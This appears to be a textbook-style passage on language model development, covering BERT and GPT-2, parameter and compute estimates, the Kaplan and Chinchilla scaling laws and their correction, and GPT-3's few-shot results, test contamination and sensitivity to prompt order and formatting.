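Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, objected to the causal mask because a model that classifies a finished sentence has no reason to ignore the words to the right. Their model, BERT, is an encoder in which every position can read from every other. It cannot train on next-token prediction, because the next token would already be visible, so it learns to predict the original tokens at 15% of positions. The training program replaces 80% of these tokens with a blank marker. Because the marker never occurs in later use, the program replaces another 10% with random tokens and leaves the last 10%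 unchanged. BERT also learned to predict whether one passage followed another in the source text.

BERT came in two sizes, with 110 million and 340 million parameters. Devlin and colleagues made the smaller one the same size as GPT. On GLUE, a collection of language tests, GPT averaged 75.1, the smaller BERT 79.6 and the larger BERT 82.1. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reading in both directions, because BERT also trained on Wikipedia, which has about three times as many words as the books. Because of its objective, BERT gets a training signal from only 15% of positions and has no natural way to continue a text.

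OpenAI kept next-token prediction for GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on millions of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) reports GPT-2's results without any fine-tuning. Given a document and questions about it, the model scored 55 on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. According to the paper, it matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using CoQA's 127,000 training examples. GPT-2 did all its tasks with one set of parameters, whereas fine-tuning GPT or BERT produced a separate model for each task.

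### Counting parameters and operations

The size of a transformer follows almost entirely from two numbers, the number of blocks and the width d of the running vector. An attention layer has four tables of parameters, for queries, keys, values and output. Counting all heads together, each table has d × d entries, which makes 4d². The feed-forward layer usually expands the vector to 4d numbers and shrinks it again, so its two tables hold 4d² entries each, or 8d² in total. A model therefore has about

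N ≈ 12 × blocks × d²

parameters, leaving out the embeddings and a few small items.

| Model | Blocks | Width | 12 × blocks × width² | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 | 768 | 85 million | about 100 million |
| BERT, large | 24 | 1,024 | 302 million | 340 million |
| GPT-2 | 48 | 1,600 | 1.47 billion | 1.5 billion |
| GPT-3 | 96 | 12,288 | 173.9 billion | 175 billion |

Most of the gap between the last two columns comes from the embeddings. Their share of the parameters shrinks as models grow, from about a quarter in GPT to well under 1% in GPT-3.

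Computation is almost as easy to estimate. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training also has to work backwards through the network to find out how each parameter affects the loss, and this takes about twice as much again. The total is 6N operations per token, so training on D tokens takes

C ≈ 6ND

operations. For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of parameters that each token uses, not the number the computer stores.

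The rule leaves out the comparisons between positions, which take more computation as the text gets longer. For GPT-3, with its 2,048 tokens, they add less than 2%. At around 12d tokens, or about 147,000 for GPT-3, they would take as much computation as everything else together, so the rule does not work for very long texts.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, some 14,000 times the estimate for the big translation model of 2017. A machine that sustained a quadrillion operations a second would need ten years to do this.

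### The scaling laws of 2020

Nobody spends that much on a single training run without some idea of the result. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, provided one a few months before GPT-3. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text, and measured the loss on text they had held back. Then they fitted formulas to the results. When only one of the three resources was in short supply, the loss was close to

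L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

where C is in days of work for the quadrillion-operation machine. These are power laws, which means that each doubling multiplies the loss by the same factor. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, doubling the data by 6%, and doubling the computation by a little over 3%. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the first formula gives a loss of 2.30, or a perplexity of 10. With ten times as many parameters, the loss is 1.93 and the perplexity 6.9. The returns are steady but expensive, since halving the loss through computation alone would take about a million times as much of it.

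The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide blocks came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower blocks. As the loss on web text fell, the loss on books and Wikipedia fell too, staying higher by a roughly constant amount.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the same data. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but did worse on later tokens, where there is more context to use. This fits what Karpathy and colleagues found in 2015, that a much larger LSTM mostly corrected local errors. The comparison is also better evidence for the transformer than the 2017 translation scores, because both architectures had the same training text and context length. The obvious explanation is that transformers have direct access to distant tokens, although the loss curves alone cannot establish this.

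Kaplan and colleagues concluded that as the computation C available for training grows, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the computation should make the model more than five times larger and train it on less than twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems odd given the exponents above, in which data helps more than parameters. Kaplan and colleagues based this advice on another finding, that larger models need fewer tokens to reach the same loss.

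GPT-3 followed this advice and was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Brown and colleagues found that the power law for computation held for another two orders of magnitude, with only slight deviations. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory to explain the laws, and they showed that two of them must eventually contradict each other, because the law for computation would predict a lower loss than the law for data allows. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 10,000 days of computation on the same machine, give or take a factor of ten, and GPT-3 had used more than a third of that.

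### Chinchilla and the case for more data

In 2022 the advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best use of a budget in three ways. First they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and looked for the lowest loss at each level of computation. Then they fixed nine budgets and varied the model size within each, which gave a curve with a clear lowest point. Finally they fitted one formula to all the runs:

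L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since nobody can always guess the next word. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little data. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Kaplan's simple power laws have no term like E, so the loss they give would fall toward zero as the model grew.

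To find the best model size for a compute budget C, one replaces D with C / 6N and finds the N with the lowest loss. This N grows as C^a, where a = β / (α + β). The three methods gave values for a of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. Since these three values are close to 0.5, parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate. Training programs normally lower it towards the end of a run, which improves the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their runs, so the learning rate was still high when they read off losses partway through. This made short runs look worse than they would have been with a schedule planned for their length. Kaplan and colleagues had tested various schedules on a small model and thought the choice mostly irrelevant. Many of their models also had fewer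 than 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

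DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, which used about the same computation as the company's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. On 62 tasks from another benchmark, BIG-bench, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

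Only these two runs were done at full scale, and they differed in more than size and data. Chinchilla also used a newer training algorithm and stored its parameters more precisely during training. Both changes lowered the loss in tests on smaller models, so they probably account for some of the gain. In a cleaner but much smaller test, a model with 2.80 billion parameters did better than one with 4.74 billion, the size Kaplan's rule recommends for 10²¹ operations.

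### An error in the fitted formula

The third method had a mistake in it. With the published formula, the best ratio for a model of Chinchilla's size would have been about 70 tokens per parameter, not the 20 that Chinchilla used and the other two methods supported. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published graph and fitted the formula again:

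L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

This gives an a of 0.51 and a ratio of about 20, in agreement with the other methods. One of the lead researchers on the original paper confirmed that their program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting procedure stopped too early. Rounding β to 0.28 in the paper made the fit even worse. The early stop also explained a suspiciously narrow margin of error for a, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a margin this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

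A second refit, in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), put a at about 0.50, with a margin of error more than forty times wider than the original's. Growing parameters and data equally therefore looks well supported, but the individual numbers in the formula are less certain. In the 2024 refit, for example, B is 2085 with a standard error of 1293.

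The Chinchilla procedure is still widely used, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a study of how uncertain such estimates can be. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the second method and tests several alternatives on simulated data with known answers. In a deliberately difficult case with added noise, the standard version of the third method missed the exponent by as much as 44%. The best ratio of tokens to parameters may also depend on the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the best ratio was lower for better data.

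GPT-3's training took 3.15 × 10²³ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N and C = 120N², so the same compute would train a balanced model with about 51 billion parameters on about 1 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives the real GPT-3 a penalty of 0.059 for its limited size and 0.132 for its limited data, for a total loss of 2.01. The balanced model has penalties of 0.091 and 0.084, for a total of 1.99. (GPT-3 used different text and tokens from the models in the fit, so only the comparison is meaningful.) The balanced model's loss is less than 1% lower, but the greater benefit is that it is less than a third of the size and needs less than a third of the computation to run.

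### The cost of using a model

The Chinchilla rule of twenty tokens per parameter is best only if training compute is all that matters. After training, a model uses about 2N operations for every token it processes or generates, so developers who expect many users should train a smaller model on more tokens than the rule suggests. Kaplan and colleagues had already mentioned this in an appendix. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes it as a deliberate strategy among developers.

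A rough calculation with the corrected formula suggests that a model of 25 billion parameters would need about 2.8 trillion training tokens to match the loss of the balanced 51-billion model. Training it would take about a third more computation, but running it would take half as much per token. After about 2 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model would have used less computation in total.

Developers now also use computation in ways that neither formula includes. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This training aims to raise the score, not to lower the loss on existing text. Many current models also write out long working before they answer. To write 10,000 tokens of working, a model with 51 billion parameters performs about 10¹⁵ operations, a hundred times as many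 as for an answer of 100 tokens. The predicted loss is the same in both cases because N and D are the same, but the longer attempt may solve a problem that the shorter one does not.

### Average loss and individual tasks

A scaling law predicts the average loss over all the tokens in a large body of text, and a single task may account for very few of them. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a larger model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 where a smaller one gave it 0.01. The larger model can usually add, while the smaller one cannot. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.11, but the average loss falls by only about 0.000045. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss differs by about 0.02 between two runs of the same model by chance, so nobody could see the change in the loss curve.

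Models with lower loss tend to do better on tests. Brown and colleagues found consistent gains across a broad range of tasks as their models grew. But it is hard to tell in advance how much a given drop in loss will improve test results. The corrected formula puts Chinchilla's loss only about 0.03 below Gopher's, and it gives no way to predict Chinchilla's 7.6-point gain on exam questions or its lower score in formal logic. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability. Researchers still dispute the evidence for sudden gains on particular tasks.

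The laws give even less information about how a model makes its predictions. The 6-block and 48-block models had nearly the same loss, but the first can pass information between positions at most six times in succession, and the second up to 48 times. They may well have reached similar average losses by different computations, and the loss alone can't show whether they did.

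## What GPT-3 did with a few examples

A loss curve does not show which tasks a model can do, so researchers have to test it on each one. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen existing datasets and several tasks of their own, without fine-tuning it for any of them. The only information GPT-3 received about a task was in its prompt, the text that a user gives a model as input. They used the term "in-context learning" to mean improving at a task by using material in the prompt, without any change to the weights.

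To see how this ability depends on size, they trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The name GPT-3 usually means the largest. All eight trained on 300 billion tokens and can process up to 2,048 tokens at a time. About 60% of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from selected web pages, books and Wikipedia.

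### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts

A lecture from the University of Edinburgh explains the method with this example from the GPT-3 paper:

```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
cheese =>
```

The model continues the text, and a good continuation is "fromage". This is a one-shot prompt, because it has one worked example. Without the middle line it would be a zero-shot prompt, which has only an instruction. A few-shot prompt has several worked examples, typically 10 to 100, which is how many fit into 2,048 tokens.

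Brown and colleagues drew the worked examples for each test question at random from the dataset's training portion. Where a dataset had separate development data, they used it to try several numbers of examples and kept the best number for the final test. "Few-shot" therefore describes what the model receives with each question, and the researchers needed many more labelled examples to run the whole test.

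The wording of a prompt sometimes changed along with the number of examples. For translation, the zero-shot prompt was a question asking for the translation, while the prompts with examples used pairs of sentences joined by an equals sign. Some of the difference between zero-shot and few-shot scores may therefore come from the wording.

For open questions, the model wrote an answer and a program compared it with the accepted ones. In multiple-choice tests the model did not have to write anything. The program calculated how probable the model made each option, usually as an average per token so that long options were not at a disadvantage. For three datasets it used a ratio instead:

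P(option | question) / P(option | "Answer:")

One question asks which skin surface produces the most heat when George rubs his hands together. Suppose "dry palms" has a probability of 0.02 after the question and 0.01 after the word "Answer:" alone, while "wet palms" has 0.03 and 0.06. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, so the program records "dry palms", the correct answer, even though "wet palms" was more probable after the question. A good multiple-choice score therefore doesn't mean the model would write the right answer itself.

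### Scores with and without examples

The table gives GPT-3's results on nine tests. F1 here measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. Most of the earlier results in the last column come from systems that other researchers had trained on the task.

| Test | Measure | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | accuracy | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
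| WebQuestions (factual questions) | accuracy | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | F1 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| DROP (reading with numbers) | F1 | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | accuracy | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | accuracy | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| HellaSwag (best ending to a story) | accuracy | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
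| ARC Challenge (school science) | accuracy | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 78.5 |
| French to English | BLEU | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |

One of GPT-3's best results was on TriviaQA, where it had to answer from its parameters alone. Given 64 examples, it scored higher than a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents. Its French translation result also beat the best supervised system that Brown and colleagues had found, but they did not know the translation literature well and doubted that system's score was the best achieved.

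GPT-2 scored 55 on CoQA without fine-tuning, and GPT-3 scored 81.5 without examples. Adding examples raised GPT-3's score by only 3.5 points, so most of the progress on this test came from a larger model with more training. On HellaSwag and ARC, examples made almost no difference.

The LAMBADA benchmark shows one way examples can help. The model must predict the last word of a passage, but nothing in the passage indicates that exactly one word is missing, so the model may give a high probability to the start of a longer continuation. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises. With fifteen examples in the prompt, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%, but with only one it fell to 72.5%. The examples lowered the 125-million-parameter model's accuracy from 42.7% to 22.0%. They seem to have clarified the task for the large model, and may not have taught it anything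 about how stories end.

Models from 2026 score well above GPT-3 on several of these tests. The open base model described in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), for instance, reaches 83.3% on TriviaQA, 90.1% on HellaSwag and 80.8% on WinoGrande with five examples.

### Larger models gained more from examples

On average, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores. The table shows this for SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, with 32 examples per task. TriviaQA scores followed a different pattern.

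| Parameters | SuperGLUE, zero-shot | SuperGLUE, few-shot | TriviaQA, zero-shot | TriviaQA, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 40.6 | 50.2 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 49.6 | 60.0 | 19.7 | 32.1 |
| 13 billion | 54.4 | 66.9 | 41.8 | 57.5 |
| 175 billion | 58.2 | 73.2 | 64.3 | 71.2 |

On SuperGLUE, the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores grows from 9.6 points for the smallest model to 15.0 for the largest. On TriviaQA, the gap is widest at 13 billion parameters, at 15.7 points, and shrinks to 6.9 for the largest model, perhaps because that model needs no examples to answer most of the questions it can get right.

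WiC, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, also inflates the gap. In this task, the models must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. All eight scored 0% without examples, although guessing would give about 50%, so the low score must come from the way the test was set up. If the models merely guessed once they had examples, WiC alone would account for about six points of the gap at every model size, so it can't explain why the gap widens.

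Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models are perhaps better at learning from a prompt. On the official SuperGLUE test, GPT-3 averaged 71.8. BERT-Large averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. In Brown and colleagues' own trials, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to outscore BERT-Large.

### Where the examples did not help

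With 32 examples, GPT-3 scored 49.4% on WiC, no better than chance. Rephrasing the question in several ways did not help. On ANLI, the model must classify a statement as following from a passage, contradicting it or doing neither, so guessing gives about 33%. The smaller models stayed near that level in all three rounds. GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2%, and only the last is clearly better than chance. The best fine-tuned model scored 48.3% in the third round.

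Both tasks require comparing two pieces of text. Brown and colleagues suspected that the causal mask was part of the problem. BERT, which has no causal mask, scored 69.6% on WiC. That fits the explanation, but BERT had also been fine-tuned on the task. Separating the two effects would require training a model of GPT-3's size without the mask, which Brown and colleagues left for future work.

### Arithmetic

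A model may do well on an existing dataset only because its training text had similar questions and answers. Brown and colleagues therefore also invented tasks that were less likely to appear in that text, starting with arithmetic. Each of ten tests had 2,000 random problems written in words, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and the answer had to be exactly right. Each few-shot prompt included 50 solved problems.

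| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.2% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 27.4% | 29.2% |

The labels slightly overstate the length of the numbers. The numbers for "three-digit" addition ranged from 0 to 999, so about a fifth of the problems had at least one number with fewer than three digits.

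The 13-billion-parameter model did much worse, solving 55.5% of the two-digit additions and 8.4% of the three-digit ones with 50 examples. Oddly, it solved more of the two-digit additions, 73.0%, with a single example. Because there was no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, the results cannot show whether the ability appears suddenly or gradually over that range.

To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the sums, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit problems in two forms, such as "509 + 488 =" and "509 plus 488". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 got about 1,604 of the additions right, so at least 1,587 of its correct answers were to sums that the search had not found. They also noticed that it often failed to carry a 1, a mistake that would give 114 instead of 124 for 48 plus 76. They took this as a sign that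 the model was attempting the calculation rather than looking the answer up in a table, but they did not report how many of the errors were of this kind.

The search makes it very unlikely that GPT-3 copied most of the three-digit answers from sums written in those two forms. But the search would have missed the same sums in a table or in different words. It also did not cover two-digit addition, which is much easier to memorise because there are only 10,000 possible problems, compared with a million for three digits. The perfect score on two-digit sums is therefore weaker evidence of calculation than the 80.2% on three-digit sums.

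A model could also do something between copying an answer and applying a general method. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) examines GPT-J and GPT-Neo, two smaller families of models whose training text researchers could search. These models did better on problems with numbers that were common in that text, and the advantage generally grew with more examples in the prompt. If a model had a fully general method of addition, its accuracy should not depend on how common a number is. The finding is a correlation in models other than GPT-3, but a search for exact sums could not detect this kind of dependence on the training text.

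Newer models are much better at arithmetic, though they still make mistakes when carrying. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) found that Qwen3.5-2B, with about a ninetieth of GPT-3's parameters, solved 66.6% of one- and two-digit multiplications without examples. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading models of 2025 on adding numbers of up to 100 digits and writing just the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were wrong carries next to a column that added up to 9 or 10, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the two numbers. A version of Gemini that could run short programs made far fewer errors.

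### Scrambled and invented words

In another set of tests, GPT-3 had to recover a word from a distorted version of it. Brown and colleagues distorted 10,000 common words in five ways. The few-shot prompts had 100 examples.

| Distortion | Example | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols inserted between letters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
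| Letters shuffled, except the first and last two | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Letters rotated | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Letters shuffled, except the first and last | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
| Word reversed | stcejbo → objects | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

These tasks are hard for a model that reads tokens instead of letters, because it must have learned during training how its tokens are spelled. This may be why models of every size failed at reversing words, although Brown and colleagues did not explain the failure.

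"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" concluded that GPT-3 appeared to learn the other four tasks from the prompt, since it could rarely do them without examples and they were unlikely to occur in the training text. However, all five tasks used the same instruction, "Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word", which doesn't specify deleting punctuation or rotating the letters. GPT-3 may therefore have scored poorly without examples because the prompt didn't identify the task, and the examples may have supplied that information. Web pages are full of text with stray symbols in it, so GPT-3 could well have learned to ignore them during training. Testing this explanation would have required zero-shot prompts that described each distortion precisely.

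Made-up words also keep the training text from supplying the answer. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 a finished example, then defined a word they had invented and asked it to use the word in a sentence. When the prompt defined "screeg" as swinging a sword at something, GPT-3 wrote a sentence that began "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". The verb is in the past tense, though oddly spelled, and the scene is at least plausible.

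GPT-3 could not have learned the meaning of "screeg" in training, so it must have used the definition in the prompt. This clearly shows that new information in a prompt can affect the output, but it is a weak test of learning a new task. GPT-3 generated only five sentences, and the researchers judged them themselves, though they reported all five. Most of the definitions also named a familiar category. For "Gigamuru", defined as a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote about a gift from an uncle that the speaker loves to play at home, which would work just as well for a guitar.

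### Test questions in the training data

Most of GPT-3's training text came from the web, so it could include the questions and answers of the tests used to evaluate the model. Before training, Brown and colleagues tried to remove these overlaps with a program that cut any run of 13 words that also occurred in a test, along with the 200 characters on either side. A bug made the program fail on long documents such as books, so some overlaps remained. By the time the researchers found the bug, retraining the model would have been too expensive.

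"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" estimated how much overlap between the tests and the training text had affected GPT-3's scores. For each test, the paper flagged every question that shared a run of words with the training text, usually 8 to 13 words long depending on the test. It then compared GPT-3's overall score with its score on the unflagged, or "clean", questions. If GPT-3 had memorised the answers, it should have done worse on the clean questions.

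| Test | Share flagged | Score on all questions | Score on clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 17% | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| CoQA | 64% | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| LAMBADA | 43% | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 29% | 82.3 | 79.3 |
| DROP | 93% | 36.5 | 29.5 |

(The researchers ran these tests with a different random choice of examples, so the CoQA score differs slightly from the one given earlier.)

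Most scores barely changed on the clean questions, even though a quarter of the tests had more than half of their questions flagged. Many of the matches were harmless. For DROP, the training text contained the passages but none of the questions or answers, and the few clean questions left were probably harder. The fall on PIQA was more suspicious. A model 25 times smaller, which should be much worse at memorising, showed a similar fall, so the clean questions may have been harder there too. Brown and colleagues could not prove this and put an asterisk on the result. They also put one on the result for the Winograd test, a set of 273 pronoun puzzles, because 132 of them were in the training text in a different format. They dropped five language-modelling tests because nearly all of their text was in the training data.

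The comparison is reassuring about TriviaQA and CoQA, but clean questions might be easier than the rest, which would hide the effect of memorising. Brown and colleagues considered this unlikely because so many of the differences were close to zero. The search also could not detect reworded questions, so a "clean" question might not be new to the model.

Test sets still leak into language models, and whether a score can be trusted depends on both the test and the model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports how much of each test set leaked into four recent base models. For OpenBookQA, a science test also used to evaluate GPT-3, the figure is 85.4% for ERNIE-5.5-Flash and zero for the other three. For TriviaQA, it is at most 0.3% for all four.

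### Learning a task or recognising one

The examples in a prompt could improve GPT-3's answers in two ways. The model might learn a new task from them, or it might have already learned the task in training and use the examples only to identify it. Brown and colleagues said they could not tell which was happening. They saw the two as ends of a spectrum, with cases in between such as recognising a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, and expected GPT-3's position on it to vary by task.

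GPT-3 must mostly be recognizing translation as a task it learned in training, because nobody can learn French from 64 pairs of sentences. Brown and colleagues thought that unscrambling words and using invented words were the tasks most likely to be learned from scratch, although the shared instruction weakens the case for unscrambling. Reynolds and McDonell argued for recognition in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), after finding that a well-written zero-shot prompt could outperform a few-shot one.

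More test scores of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because under either one accuracy would rise as the prompt gets more examples. GPT-3's weights are the same with and without the examples, so any difference in how it arrives at an answer must be in its activations, which Brown and colleagues did not study.

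## Testing a model that was trained for no particular task

OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights, so other researchers studied the model by sending it prompts over the internet and analysing the text it returned. To test whether GPT-3 could turn phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, a researcher wrote a few examples in a prompt and looked at how the model continued the text.

People discovered what GPT-3 and its successors could do only after training them, by testing one task at a time. Many researchers contributed to BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Even so, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) points out that probably nobody knows the full range of tasks such a model can do when given a few examples.

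This also makes failures harder to interpret, because either the model or the prompt may be at fault. Brown and colleagues suspected that the causal mask caused GPT-3's failure on WiC, the word-meaning task. Two years later PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, did better than chance on WiC. As Wei and colleagues noted, PaLM is also a decoder, so that design does not rule out success on the task. In other cases, the same model succeeds once someone rewrites the prompt.

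### The order of the examples

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, changed only the order of the examples in the prompt. For one task, labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, they tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes with all 24 orders of four labelled examples. Some orders gave an accuracy of over 85%, close to that of a model fine-tuned on the task, while others gave about 50%, no better than guessing.

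An order of the examples that worked well for one model did not necessarily work well for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 but 51.6% with the next size down. The scores for the different orders had a correlation of only 0.05 between the GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

With most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly every test sentence the same label. About half of the sentences were positive, so a model that always answers "positive" scores about 50%, however well it can tell the two kinds apart. Lu and colleagues used this to find better orders without more labelled data. They had the model generate new sentences, then kept the orders for which its labels on those sentences were most evenly split. For the largest GPT-2, this raised the average accuracy on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%. The model's weights had not changed, so the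 lower score had understated what it could do.

Larger models were less sensitive to the order of examples, but only on some tasks. The largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but it averaged only 71.2% at separating subjective sentences from objective ones, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Adding more examples raised the GPT-2 models' average scores but did not reliably narrow the spread. Bertsch and colleagues later found that models with room for hundreds of examples are much less sensitive to order. The problem remains for shorter prompts, and *Order Matters* (2025) reports that orders that work well everywhere are still hard to find.

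### Formatting and marking

Formatting can matter even more than order. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent layouts of a prompt. Variants of a layout such as "Passage: … || Answer: …" can differ in separator, spacing or capitalization. The choice of layout changed scores by up to 76 percentage points.

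In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character separating the worked examples in a prompt. They tested 30 punctuation marks and symbols on MMLU's exam questions. The gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but most characters lowered its score far less than the question mark did. Its average over all the characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Stating in the prompt which character separates the examples raised Qwen's score by 14.2 points, which suggests that part of the difficulty was identifying where each example ended.

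Some of the sensitivity to wording comes from how the answers are marked. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models with twelve wordings of the instructions. When they marked multiple-choice tests as Brown and colleagues had, by comparing the probabilities of the options, Gemma-2's accuracy on the science test ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they instead let the model write its answer and had a second language model compare it with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

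Hua and colleagues concluded that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation, but their own check with human markers supports a weaker conclusion. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each of six tests under all twelve wordings. For 73% of the questions, all twelve answers got the same verdict. For the other 27%, the wording changed whether the answer was right. The average score can stay almost constant despite these changes, because those in opposite directions cancel out.

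Newer models still score lower when questions are changed in ways that don't affect the right answers. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) made such changes to six multiple-choice tests. For each kind of change, the table shows how many percentage points scores fell between the unaltered questions and the worst variant.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
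|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Extra characters before and after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase of the question | 0.4 | 5.7 |

These figures are for the worst variant of each kind, so they partly reflect chance, and GPT-5 would probably have done better with more reasoning. The changes also affect some models more than others. Among six models with public weights, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. A lead of a point or two on a leaderboard may therefore depend on the format the testers happened to choose.

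In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) found that the wording of the prompt made almost no difference on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5 answered 98.8% correctly when the prompt contained only the question, 98.6% when it described an expert and a method, and 98.6% when it asked for only the answer letter. These results are compatible with *Brittlebench* because Ku changed the instructions but not the questions, the models reasoned at length before answering, and a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary.

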